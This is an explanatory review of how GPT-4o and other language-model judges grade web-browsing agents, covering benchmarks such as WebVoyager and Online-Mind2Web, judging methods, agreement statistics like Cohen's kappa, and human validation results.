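# GPT-4o as an automatic judge of web agents: reliability, agreement with humans and known biases

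## Web agents, their tasks and how agreement is measured

A web agent is a language model, with supporting software, that carries out tasks in a web browser. A user types an instruction, such as a request for the cheapest hotel room in Jakarta, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls through websites until it stops and, in most systems, returns a text answer. Developers compare agents by their success rate, the share of a fixed list of tasks that an agent completes. Someone has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Human grading is slow and costs money, so many evaluations use another language model as the judge. The judge has very often been GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, but people still cite success rates based on its grading, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer judges. Whether its judgments can be trusted depends on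 how often they match those of people, and on whether its errors tend to pass failed attempts or reject successful ones.

### From instruction to final answer

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows a complete run of one simple task. The agent must search Apple's website for the Smart Folio, an iPad cover, and find the closest pickup point to zip code 90038. The software opens the site, takes a screenshot and draws a numbered box around most of the links, buttons and text fields. The model receives the instruction, the screenshot and a short text description of each numbered element. It writes a brief "thought" and then a single action, such as a click on element 8. The software performs the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model.

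This cycle repeats for at most 15 steps. The agent can click, type, scroll, wait, go back, jump to Google or answer. In the Apple task, the last screenshot shows the pickup information, and the agent ends the run with the final answer "Apple Tower Theatre", the name of a store in Los Angeles.

The model that an agent or a judge runs on is called its backbone, and the same model can serve as the backbone of both. An agent's backbone can be replaced, and He et al. ran the same software on GPT-4 Turbo with vision, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Some agents read the page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of its elements made for screen readers, instead of or alongside the screenshot.

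A judge grades the trajectory, the record of one attempt. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a sequence (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T), where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action. The number of steps, T, ranges from a handful for filling in a form to hundreds for long workflows. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025), a report on a small Microsoft agent, also includes the model's thoughts at each step. However, *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's Operator gives no intermediate thoughts and that the research agent SeeAct returns no final answer. A judging method that requires either one cannot grade every agent.

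### Why live websites are hard to grade

Grading is harder when a task has no fixed correct answer to compare against. He et al. wrote reference answers for the 643 tasks in their benchmark, but only 22.3% of the tasks, about 143, had a stable "golden" answer for which they could list all acceptable responses. The other 500 or so have only a "possible" answer, which is one example of a correct response. Some of these tasks ask for a summary, which can be worded in many ways. Others have too many correct answers to list, or have answers that change over time, such as flight prices. For example, "Taylor Swift" correctly answered a question about the musician in the BBC's music headlines only while that headline was up.

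Time and place can also change the task. For *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited all 643 tasks; they work at Emergence AI, which develops its own web agent. More than 75 tasks contain fixed calendar dates, many of them now in the past, so evaluators have to move the dates before an agent can attempt the task. One team added eight months, but many others do not explain what they did. A later date can make the task harder by requiring more clicks through a calendar. The answer to a search for locksmiths "open now" in Texas City depends on the time of day, and ESPN may show or hide ice hockey on its homepage depending on the visitor's location.

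Graders can disagree about what a task's wording means even when the web page has not changed. One task tells the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre. That could mean completing a reservation, but Akkil and colleagues take the usual intent to be finding a suitable hotel. Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-7B to stop at "critical points", such as just before a purchase or reservation, and hand control back to the user. A grader who expects a completed reservation would fail this agent for doing what its developers intended.

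Some tasks, such as submitting a form or applying a filter, end in an action and require no answer. The grader has to judge from the screenshots and the list of actions whether the agent did what was asked. Other tasks require both an action and an answer. One example from He and colleagues asks for a one-way flight from Dublin to Athens and an analysis of the price graph for the next two months. The agent replied that it had analysed the graph, which showed the price trends. He and colleagues present this run as a success, although the reply gives no prices and describes no trend.

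An agent can also find the right information and fail to pass it on. An annotator working for Rosset and colleagues at first gave credit to an agent that had reached the correct transit page and extracted a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps, even though its final answer didn't include the list. In other cases, an agent does everything properly but meets a login wall or a sold-out product. Rosset and colleagues therefore score the process (how well the agent acted given what it encountered) separately from the outcome (whether the user got what they asked for). Success rates on web benchmarks normally refer to the outcome.

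### The benchmarks

Benchmark designers have either frozen the web, copied parts of it, or sent agents to the live sites and accepted the difficulties above.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. Each task comes with page snapshots and the sequence of actions a person took to complete it. The agent predicts the next action at each step and never runs on the live site, so the test penalises a valid route that differs from the recorded one.

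*WebArena* (2023) provides 812 tasks on four working, self-hosted web applications: a shop, a forum, a platform for collaborative software development and a content management system. Because the designers control the sites, they can use rule-based checks to decide whether the agent reached the goal. These checks are hand-written tests for a required web address, page element or answer string.

WebVoyager is a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 popular live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. GPT-4 Turbo generated most of the tasks from examples, some adapted from Mind2Web, and people checked them. The name also refers to He and colleagues' agent and to their judging method, so the term "WebVoyager score" is ambiguous.

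Mind2Web-Live tests agents on real websites, using tasks from Mind2Web. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) re-examined 780 tasks about a year after the original release, found that 96 had expired, and kept 542, of which 104 form the test set. An agent succeeds if it passes every "key node", a step that any valid route must include. For example, to find a list of upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, it must filter by genre and sort by popularity, in either order. They left out tasks that mention specific dates or times, but their evaluation rules still need repair when a site changes.

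Online-Mind2Web, by Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They classed 83 tasks as easy, 143 as medium and 74 as hard, according to the number of steps a person needs. Before building the benchmark, they sampled 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found 47% invalid or out of date. They excluded ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection, and had people label the trajectories of six agents.

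### Measuring agreement

In a hypothetical example, people watch 100 trajectories and label 40 as successes and 60 as failures, and a judge grades the same 100.

| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| Judge: fail | 4 | 45 | 49 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

In this field, a "positive" is normally a successful trajectory, as *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) defines it. A false positive is a failed trajectory that the judge passes, and a false negative is a successful one that the judge fails. Most of the usual measures can be calculated directly from the table.

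| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of all trajectories on which judge and people give the same verdict | (36 + 45) / 100 = 81% |
| Precision | Of the trajectories the judge passes, the share people also call successes | 36 / 51 = 71% |
| Recall | Of the trajectories people call successes, the share the judge passes | 36 / 40 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Of the trajectories people call failures, the share the judge passes | 15 / 60 = 25% |
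| False negative rate | Of the trajectories people call successes, the share the judge fails | 4 / 40 = 10% |
| Success-rate gap | Judge's success rate minus the human one | 51 − 40 = +11 points |

The gap depends only on the difference between the two kinds of error, here 15 minus 4. A judge with 15 false positives and 15 false negatives would report the right success rate while misjudging 30 trajectories out of 100. Every measure in the table also treats the human verdict as correct, but people disagree with each other. The graduate students who labelled phone-agent runs for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* agreed on 88.4% of pairwise comparisons before discussing the disputed cases.

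Some agreement comes about by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. In the example the judge passes 51% of trajectories and people pass 40%. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would say "success" on 0.51 × 0.40 = 20.4% of trajectories and both would say "failure" on 0.49 × 0.60 = 29.4%. Chance agreement is the sum, 49.8%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

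κ = (0.81 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) = 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Several of these figures depend on the agent being tested as well as the judge. If the same judge, with a false positive rate of 25% and a recall of 90%, evaluates a weaker agent that succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, it passes 18 of the 20 successes and 20 of the 80 failures. Precision falls from 71% to 47%, so more than half of the passed runs are failures, and kappa falls from 0.62 to 0.49. The agreement rate falls only from 81% to 78%.

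The agreement rate is most misleading when nearly all attempts fail. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, a judge that marks every attempt as a failure without looking at it still agrees with people on 90 of them. Chance agreement is also 90% (0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0, and recall is also 0. Most of the agents that Xue and colleagues tested completed only about 30% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. For such an agent, a judge that always answered "failure" would agree with people about 70% of the time.

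Two published comparisons show how much percent agreement and kappa can differ. *AgentLTL* (2026), a study of agents that call software tools, compared a language-model judge with an automatic check of whether each answer rested on retrieved evidence. Over 1,917 runs the two agreed 77.6% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.09. The check accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, and with pass rates that low, unrelated verdicts would agree about 75% of the time. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with people on 50 answers, with the reference answers in view. Both accepted 6 and rejected 42, and they disagreed on the other two. The model therefore agreed with people on 96% of the answers, while a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 86%. The model's kappa of 0.83 shows that it was separating right answers from wrong ones.

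Papers use "false positive rate" for three different quantities. All three divide the number of failures that the judge passed, but by different totals. In the example, the 15 false positives are 25% of the 60 human-labelled failures, 29% of the 51 runs the judge passed, and 15% of all 100 runs. From here on, the term means the share of human-labelled failures that the judge passed.

Rosset and colleagues use "false positive rate" in two senses within one paper. In their main comparison of judges, it is the share of human-labelled failures that a judge marks as successes. In an appendix, an expert reviewed 30 trajectories that the annotators of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled web trajectories, had labelled successes, and rejected 8. The appendix also calls this 8/30, or 0.27, a false positive rate, although the denominator is the trajectories that the annotators had labelled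 successes.

Awadallah and colleagues report that the automatic verifiers that filtered their training data agreed with people 83.3% of the time. They put the verifiers' false negative rate at 18.4% and the false positive rate at 16.7%, but give no denominators for any of these figures. The two error rates cannot both be shares of all runs, because they add up to 35.1%, and verifiers and people disagreed on only 16.7%. If they are shares of human-labelled failures and successes respectively, total disagreement has to lie between them, and it could be 16.7% only if people had labelled almost none of the runs as successes. The 16.7% false positive rate is therefore not safe to compare with false positive rates from other work.

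## What each judge is shown and how it decides

Two judges that run on the same model can give opposite verdicts on the same attempt, because researchers give them different parts of the agent's trajectory and different instructions. The WebVoyager judge, Autonomous Evaluation, AgentTrek and WebJudge are four judging methods that recur in work on web agents. Each consists of a set of inputs and one or more prompts, and can run on any model that accepts those inputs. The WebVoyager judge and Autonomous Evaluation originally used GPT-4V, OpenAI's earlier vision model. Xue and colleagues later ran all four methods on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and compared the verdicts with human ones.

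### The WebVoyager judge

He et al. give their judge the task, the agent's final answer and the last k screenshots, with k chosen by the evaluator. With k = 1, the only screenshot is of the page where the agent stopped. In the "full" setting the judge receives every screenshot, and the 15-step limit keeps their number small. The judge gets no list of actions, so it has to work out from the screenshots whether the agent applied a filter or pressed a button. The human graders in the same study received the actions as well as all the screenshots.

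The score depends on k, the number of screenshots the judge receives. On the same 300 tasks, GPT-4V judged 47.7% of attempts successful when it received one screenshot and 58.3% when it received them all. Its agreement with people also rose, which suggests that the evidence for many successful attempts appears on an earlier page.

The prompt describes the screenshots as visual proof of what the agent did. It tells the judge not to browse or book anything itself, and not to assume anything the screenshots do not show. If a task has several parts, such as locating a garage and summarising its reviews, the agent fails if it misses any of them. The judge explains its reasoning and then writes "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS". He and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.

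The prompt also tells the judge that the screenshots are authentic, but that a language model wrote the answer at the end of the run and may have made mistakes. If the answer contradicts a screenshot, the judge should trust the screenshot, but it should believe the answer on anything that no screenshot shows.

The second instruction makes sense when k is small, because an agent may have read a price on its fourth page while the judge receives only the last three screenshots. But the judge can also accept an invented price if no screenshot contradicts it. The instruction is also hard to reconcile with the earlier one against assuming anything the screenshots do not show, and the prompt does not specify which takes priority.

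### Autonomous Evaluation

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, made a different choice about evidence. Their judge receives the task, the agent's list of actions and only the final screenshot. In preliminary experiments, adding earlier screenshots did not improve the verdicts, probably because the models of early 2024 handled long inputs poorly. (The first author is Jiayi Pan. Yichen Pan led the separate team that built Mind2Web-Live.)

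The prompt for web tasks also includes the agent's final answer, or "N/A" if there is none. When the user wants information, the answer must contain it or state that it is not available, and an agent that replies with an error message has failed. When the user wants to reach a particular page or change content, the judge decides from the actions and the final page and can disregard the answer.

The prompt also includes a warning about missing steps. If the user asks for a shop's most-searched items, the agent should sort the items by number of searches before reporting the top ones. Without that action, "the task is likely to fail". The judge can check for this because it has the action list. Jiayi Pan and colleagues show a run in which it caught a missing sort that was hard to spot.

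An action list records what the agent tried to do, which may differ from what the website did. A click on "lowest price first" appears in the list whether or not the page re-sorted. If the agent then opens a product page, the final screenshot no longer shows the search results, so the judge cannot determine whether they were sorted.

Jiayi Pan and colleagues also built a two-stage version for models that cannot read screenshots well. One model describes the screenshot, and a second, text-only model gives the verdict based on the description, the task and the actions. They trained the describing model on 1,263 screenshots and withheld the task from it because, when given the task, it tended to describe things that would have been relevant but were not on the page. The description can still miss details. In one example, it left out the driving time on a map and labelled the public transport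 time as the driving time.

Both versions output a line of reasoning followed by "success" or "failure". The team wanted these verdicts mainly to improve agents. An agent can try again after a failure, or developers can train it on the attempts the judge passed.

### AgentTrek

*AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) creates training data by collecting how-to tutorials from the internet, having an agent follow them on real websites and recording the attempts. GPT-4o then decides which attempts to keep. Its input is a single sequence, {d, r₁, a₁, r₂, a₂, …, rₙ, aₙ}, where d is the task description, each r is the agent's stated reasoning at one step and each a is the action that followed.

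An attempt passes if the agent follows the instructions and completes all the key parts of the task. The judge returns an overall verdict and an analysis of each step. For a failed attempt, it also identifies where the agent first went wrong.

The sequence contains no screenshots, although the published descriptions are not entirely consistent on this point. Xu and colleagues call their judge a vision-language evaluator. Xue and colleagues mark it as using screenshots in a table, but their text describes its inputs as the task description, actions and reasoning. If the judge works from text alone, it relies heavily on the agent's own account. When an agent writes "the results are now sorted by price", the judge has no screenshot to check that against.

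Text is cheap to process. Grading 1,000 attempts cost Xu and colleagues $3.10, compared with about $215 for running the agent on GPT-4o to produce them. They found that the judge was often stricter than human reviewers, which they regard as an advantage. That is reasonable for a training filter, which can discard some good attempts without much harm. In a benchmark, the same strictness would lower an agent's published success rate.

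Xue and colleagues applied the method to only three of their six agents (SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use) because it needs the agent's reasoning. They applied the WebVoyager judge to every agent except SeeAct, which returns no final answer.

### WebJudge and WebJudge-7B

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to keep evidence from the middle of a long run without putting every screenshot into one prompt. Operator's attempts often produced more than 100 screenshots, which can exceed the amount of input a model accepts. WebJudge works in three steps:

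1. **Key points.** The model reads the task description and lists the requirements stated in it, without adding any of its own. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating. Words such as "cheapest", "latest" and "highest-rated" become a requirement to use the website's sort function.
2. **Key screenshots.** The model looks at each screenshot separately, together with the task and the key points. It describes the image, explains whether the image contains necessary evidence, and gives a score from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more.
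3. **Verdict.** The model receives the task, the key points, the list of actions, the screenshots it kept and its reasons for keeping them. It writes down its reasoning and then "success" or "failure".

The prompt for the third step requires the filter to have a visible effect on the results and a range that exactly matches the request. If the task asks for items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the attempt fails even though every item on the page is within the user's limit, because the filter hides those between $25 and $50. Typing all the requirements into a search box also counts as failure, because a text search does not guarantee that every result meets them.

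The prompt for Online-Mind2Web includes two exceptions. An agent can still succeed if it applies the right filters and gets an empty page, and it doesn't need a filter if the page already shows all the available items. Xue and colleagues wrote a second, general-purpose prompt for other benchmarks, which omits these exceptions and adds that an agent has failed if it repeats actions without making progress. A "WebJudge" score can therefore come from either prompt.

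These rules partly grade how the agent worked. A person who only wants the right monitor may not care which filter the agent used to find it. WebJudge combines process and outcome in a single verdict, unlike the Universal Verifier, a more recent judge from Rosset and colleagues. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) also proposes checking an attempt against each constraint in its task, as an alternative to asking a model directly whether the attempt succeeded.

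WebJudge does not receive the agent's final answer. Some agents do not return one, and Xue and colleagues found that the answers often contained invented claims that misled judges. For example, when a user wanted Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use listed cars "near Kentwood" that included one in Wisconsin and another in California. Leaving out the answer prevents such claims from misleading the judge, but it also means that WebJudge cannot penalise an agent that finds the correct page and then tells the user something false, or nothing at all.

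The evidence also varies between agents. SeeAct and Agent-E take long screenshots that include parts of the page beyond the screen, while Browser Use, Claude and Operator capture only what is on the screen. A filter panel further up the page could therefore appear in one agent's screenshots but not another's. For SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, the action list names the page element and what the agent did to it. Claude's list includes the coordinates of each click, and Operator's contains its own descriptions of its actions. When Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on AgentRewardBench, they also gave the judge the agent's reasoning for each action.

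The method is expensive for long attempts because it makes one model call for each screenshot, plus one for the key points and one for the verdict. An attempt with 100 screenshots takes 102 calls, whereas the WebVoyager judge needs only one.

WebJudge-7B needs only two calls to a large model, however long the attempt, because a small open model describes and scores the screenshots. Xue and colleagues trained this model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 and a larger Qwen model. It still has to process every screenshot, but evaluators can run it on their own hardware.

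The name "WebJudge-7B" is slightly misleading, because a larger model still extracts the key points and makes the final decision. That model was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in the main experiments and GPT-4o on AgentRewardBench. Results for WebJudge-7B therefore do not show that a small model can judge web agents on its own.

### Mind2Web-Live's key nodes

Mind2Web-Live replaces the general judge with rules for each task. Yichen Pan and colleagues had annotators carry out each task on the live website and mark its key nodes, the steps that any valid route has to include. Two other people reviewed the key nodes for each task. The 542 tasks have 2,439 key nodes, an average of 4.5 per task.

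Each key node has a target and a matching rule. The target can be the web address, the particular page element that the agent used, or the value of an element, such as the text in a search box. An exact match requires the two to be identical, and an "include" match requires the address or value to contain a certain string. A semantic match asks a language model whether the content has the right meaning, so some of these checks do depend on a model, though only for a narrow question. The benchmark's own examples cover all three kinds of match:

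| Task | What the rule checks |
|---|---|
| Find limo parking with free wi-fi on Yelp | The web address includes the value "WiFi.free" |
| Add all the extra content for the game Dota 2 to a Steam basket | The agent used one exact element, which the rule locates by its position in the page's code |
| Find a large Uniqlo store in Washington | A language model decides whether the text entered is a search for Washington D.C. |

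The agent earns one point for each key node it reaches. The completion rate is the share of available points it earns, and the task success rate is the share of tasks in which it reaches every node. The original study's best agent, which ran on GPT-4, had a completion rate of 48.8% but a task success rate of 23.1%. The three targets don't include the agent's final answer, so an agent can pass an information task without reporting what it found.

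These rules break when websites change. If Yelp renamed the wi-fi value in its addresses, an agent could apply the correct filter and still fail. A rule tied to an element's position can stop working when a designer moves a button. Yichen Pan and colleagues prefer to check addresses because they tend to survive changes in layout. Over three months, they found that 7 tasks had expired and that the recorded route had changed for another 11. Their software replays the recorded steps and reports any that no longer work, but an outdated rule can fail every agent that attempts the task until a person repairs it.

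A rule can also be wrong from the start, because annotators may not think of every valid route. Yichen Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can penalise correct attempts. They suggest a model-based judge could help, but warn that its verdicts would depend on the model's abilities and might be unstable.

Success rates also vary with location. The same GPT-3.5 agent succeeded on 16.5% of tasks from a US internet address and 8.65% from a British one. The experiment does not show how much of this gap comes from the agent's own difficulties and how much from scoring rules that fit only the American version of a site.

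According to the annotations, reaching the last key node was enough to establish completion for only 46 of the 104 test tasks. For the other 58, a judge needs evidence from earlier in the attempt. The only screenshot Autonomous Evaluation receives is the final one, so it has to get that evidence from the action list.

### GPT-4o as the judge on Mind2Web-Live

Some researchers keep the Mind2Web-Live tasks but replace the key nodes with a judge. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *WebEvolver* because they were concerned that step-by-step rules would reject valid routes. They trained an agent partly on web pages simulated by another model. They excluded websites they could not reach from their network, which left 53 of the 104 test tasks. They then asked GPT-4o whether the agent had completed each one.

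The paper describes this as following the WebVoyager method, but its judge is given different evidence. The prompt in the appendix replaces the screenshots with the accessibility tree of the "result webpage". The rest is nearly identical to the original, including the instructions to examine "the screenshot" and trust it over the answer, although the listed inputs include no screenshot. The main text states that GPT-4o receives the full trajectory, while the prompt lists only the task, the accessibility tree and the answer, so it is unclear how many pages the judge received for each attempt.

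Giving the judge text instead of images could affect its verdict. Yichen Pan and colleagues note that an accessibility tree can miss some interactive elements and other important information that a screenshot captures. If the input doesn't show whether a filter is active, for example, the judge has to rely more on the agent's answer.

Fang and colleagues report no comparison between these verdicts and human ones, and no such comparison for GPT-4o grading on the Mind2Web-Live benchmark was found elsewhere. The closest available evidence comes from Online-Mind2Web, which includes 34 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, but its human comparison covers judges that had different prompts and used screenshots or the agent's reasoning.

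The published scores are close, but they cannot replace such a check because the agents, task sets and dates all differ. One GPT-4o agent scored 20.75% under Fang and colleagues' grading, and another scored 22.1% under the key nodes.

The sample is also small, so each task is worth almost two percentage points. WebEvolver's score rose from 22.64% to 28.30%, a difference of three tasks, when the agent simulated one step ahead before acting. In that version, GPT-4o both scored the simulated steps to choose the agent's next action and graded the result.

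### Where the verdicts can differ

The table below lists the evidence each method uses. Every method also uses the task description, but in the key-node method, people use it only when writing the rules.

| Method | Page evidence | Actions | Agent's reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | Last k screenshots, or all | No | No | Yes |
| Autonomous Evaluation | Final screenshot | Yes | No | Yes, if there is one |
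| AgentTrek | None in its stated input | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately |
| WebJudge | Screenshots scoring 3 or more | Yes | Only in the AgentRewardBench test | No |
| Key nodes | Web addresses and page elements | Only where a rule checks an element | No | No |
| WebEvolver's judge | Accessibility tree | Not listed in the prompt | Not listed in the prompt | Yes |

These differences can change the result. In a hypothetical shopping task, the user asks for the name and price of the cheapest 27-inch monitor under $200. The correct monitor costs $109, but the shop's default order puts it on the second page. The key nodes require the web address to show the screen size, the $200 limit and sorting by price. The WebVoyager judge receives every screenshot.

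The table shows the verdict that each method's inputs and instructions imply for four hypothetical attempts. A real model could reach a different verdict if it misread a screenshot or didn't follow its prompt.

| What the agent does | Correct verdict | WebVoyager judge | Autonomous Evaluation | AgentTrek | WebJudge | Key nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not sort, and reports a $129 monitor from the first page | Fail | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
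| Filters for under $150, sorts by price and reports the $109 monitor | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Filters and sorts correctly, but reports the price as $190 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Clicks to sort, but the page does not change; opens and reports the $129 monitor | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The agent that does not sort makes a mistake that He and colleagues saw in their own agent, which sometimes answered with a cheap product already in view instead of sorting the list first. The screenshots show a 27-inch monitor at $129, as the agent reported, but not whether it is the cheapest. The WebVoyager prompt instructs the judge to believe claims that the screenshots do not mention. Autonomous Evaluation explicitly warns its judge about missing sorts and provides a list of the agent's actions to check. AgentTrek also provides the actions,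 but its verdict may depend on how confidently the agent describes the monitor as the cheapest.

The agent that filters for under $150 gives the user the right answer, because if any monitor costs less than $150, the cheapest of those is also the cheapest under $200. WebJudge still fails the attempt because the filter does not match the requested range. The key-node rule fails it because the address does not contain the $200 limit. Readers need to know that the score measures the use of filters as well as the answer.

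When the agent reports $190 for the $109 monitor, the judges that receive both the answer and the results page can detect the contradiction. WebJudge doesn't receive the answer, and the key-node checks don't cover it. AgentTrek might receive the reported price in the agent's last action or reasoning, but it has no image of the page to compare that price with.

In the last attempt, the action list shows a click on the sort menu, and the final screenshot shows only the $129 monitor's page. Autonomous Evaluation receives no evidence that the sort failed. WebJudge can detect the failure if it keeps the screenshot of the unsorted results, and the key-node rule detects it because the address never changed. The WebVoyager judge also has that screenshot, but it has no action list or instruction to check the sorting, so it would have to notice that the prices are out of order.

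## Human checks on live websites

People have to grade real attempts by hand to measure how often judges are wrong. Two studies did this with several hundred attempts or more on live websites. WebVoyager's validation in 2024 covered one agent, and Online-Mind2Web in 2025 covered six.

### WebVoyager: one agent, 300 tasks

He et al. had three annotators grade the agent's attempt at each of 300 tasks from their set of 643. The agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo with vision. Before the annotators discussed any cases, their Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.7. They then agreed on one label per attempt, and the team compared GPT-4V's verdicts with those labels.

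| Screenshots given to GPT-4V | Attempts it passed | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last 2 | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last 3 | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 |

The table also shows that the earlier screenshots helped GPT-4V recognise successes but, on balance, didn't help it catch failures. With one screenshot, it passed 143 of the 300 attempts and disagreed with people on 74. With all the screenshots, it passed 175 and disagreed on 44. Because the human labels were the same both times, 32 more passes and 30 fewer disagreements mean that false negatives fell by 31 and false positives rose by one.

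The paper does not give the human success rate for these 300 tasks, but kappa depends on it, and only rates between 53% and 59% are consistent with all four published kappas. With the full trajectory, GPT-4V therefore had a false positive rate of 17% to 21% and a false negative rate of 9% to 13%. With one screenshot, its false negative rate was about 30%.

GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as GPT-4V did, with a kappa of 0.72 compared with 0.70. When about half of the attempts succeed, that difference corresponds to about one percentage point of agreement, or three attempts out of 300, which is too small to show that GPT-4o was the better judge. Claude 3 Opus, with a kappa of 0.60, was probably worse than both. He et al. also describe GPT-4o as the more lenient of the two OpenAI models.

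He et al. conclude that GPT-4V agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, since both kappas were about 0.7. But the human kappa compares individual annotators' labels before discussion, while GPT-4V's kappa compares its labels with the ones the annotators settled on afterwards, which should contain fewer mistakes.

A fairer test would compare one annotator with the group. At this success rate, a Fleiss's kappa of 0.7 means that any two annotators agreed on about 85% of attempts. With three annotators, that implies a two-to-one split on about 22% of attempts, so the average annotator was in the minority on about 7% and agreed with the majority on about 93%, compared with 85.3% for the judge. This calculation slightly overstates the annotators' agreement, because each one's own vote counts towards the majority, but it suggests the judge was less reliable than a single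 trained person.

People and GPT-4V each graded all 643 tasks. Their overall success rates were close, at 59.1% according to people and 57.1% according to GPT-4V, but the rates for individual websites often differed by much more.

| Website | Human success rate | GPT-4V success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursera | 73.8% | 57.9% | −15.9 points |
| Booking | 43.2% | 32.6% | −10.6 points |
| ESPN | 38.6% | 47.0% | +8.4 points |
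| Hugging Face | 44.2% | 55.8% | +11.6 points |
| All 15 websites | 59.1% | 57.1% | −2.0 points |

The GPT-4V figures are averages over three rounds of grading, and the overall rate had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points between rounds, so random variation in the judge explains little of the difference. Each website has only 40 to 45 tasks, so the 15.9-point gap on Coursera is about seven tasks. Even so, the overall gap is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out, and a different mix of websites could have produced a larger gap.

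With 300 attempts, the 85.3% figure is reasonably precise for this agent, with a range of about 81% to 89% from sampling error alone. It may not apply to other agents. An agent that tends to invent answers, for example, might mislead the judge more often. The judge and the agent also ran on the same model, so the result could include some bias in the agent's favour.

The validation doesn't cover attempts of 50 or 100 steps, because agents were limited to 15. The WebVoyager tasks were also fairly easy. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that made one Google search and opened one of the results. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web.

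### Online-Mind2Web: six agents, 300 tasks each

Xue and colleagues tested six agents on the same 300 tasks, which gave them about 1,800 attempts to grade. SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use ran on GPT-4o with a limit of 25 steps. Two more were versions of Anthropic's Computer Use, one on Claude 3.5 and one on Claude 3.7, the latter with a limit of 50 steps. The sixth was OpenAI's Operator, which the team ran through its web interface. The team started every agent on a specified website and told it not to use Google Search.

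At least two people graded each attempt, and a third settled any disagreement. They worked from the task, the list of actions and the screenshots. The paper does not report how often the first two agreed, so there is no human agreement rate to compare with the automatic judges' scores.

The annotators' evidence is also close to what WebJudge receives, and doesn't include the agent's final answer. If an agent reached the right page and then told the user something false, the annotators could still have called the attempt a success. If the WebVoyager judge, which does receive the answer, marked that attempt a failure, its verdict would count as an error. Xue and colleagues mainly blame its low agreement on the opposite problem, invented answers that led it to pass failed attempts. Still, some of WebJudge's advantage may come from having similar evidence to the annotators.

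The table gives the percentage of attempts on which each judge agreed with people. "Claude 3.5" and "Claude 3.7" refer to the two versions of Computer Use.

| Method and judge model | Mean | SeeAct | Agent-E | Browser Use | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek, GPT-4o | 66.9 | 73.0 | 64.3 | 63.3 | – | – | – |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 73.9 | – | 75.3 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 76.7 |
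| Autonomous Evaluation, GPT-4o | 79.4 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 75.5 | 71.7 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 83.6 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 81.4 | 86.3 | 79.1 | 81.8 |
| WebVoyager judge, o4-mini | 78.7 | – | 80.3 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| Autonomous Evaluation, o4-mini | 79.5 | 79.7 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 85.7 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| WebJudge-7B with o4-mini | 87.0 | 86.0 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 84.3 | 86.3 |

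The means for GPT-4o do not all cover the same agents, but the four methods rank in the same order on Agent-E and Browser Use, the only two agents that all of them graded. Average agreement on those two is 63.8% for AgentTrek, 73.3% for the WebVoyager judge, 80.5% for Autonomous Evaluation and 83.7% for WebJudge. Changing the evidence and instructions given to GPT-4o therefore raised agreement by about 20 points, while changing the model from GPT-4o to o4-mini raised WebJudge's mean by only 2.1 points.

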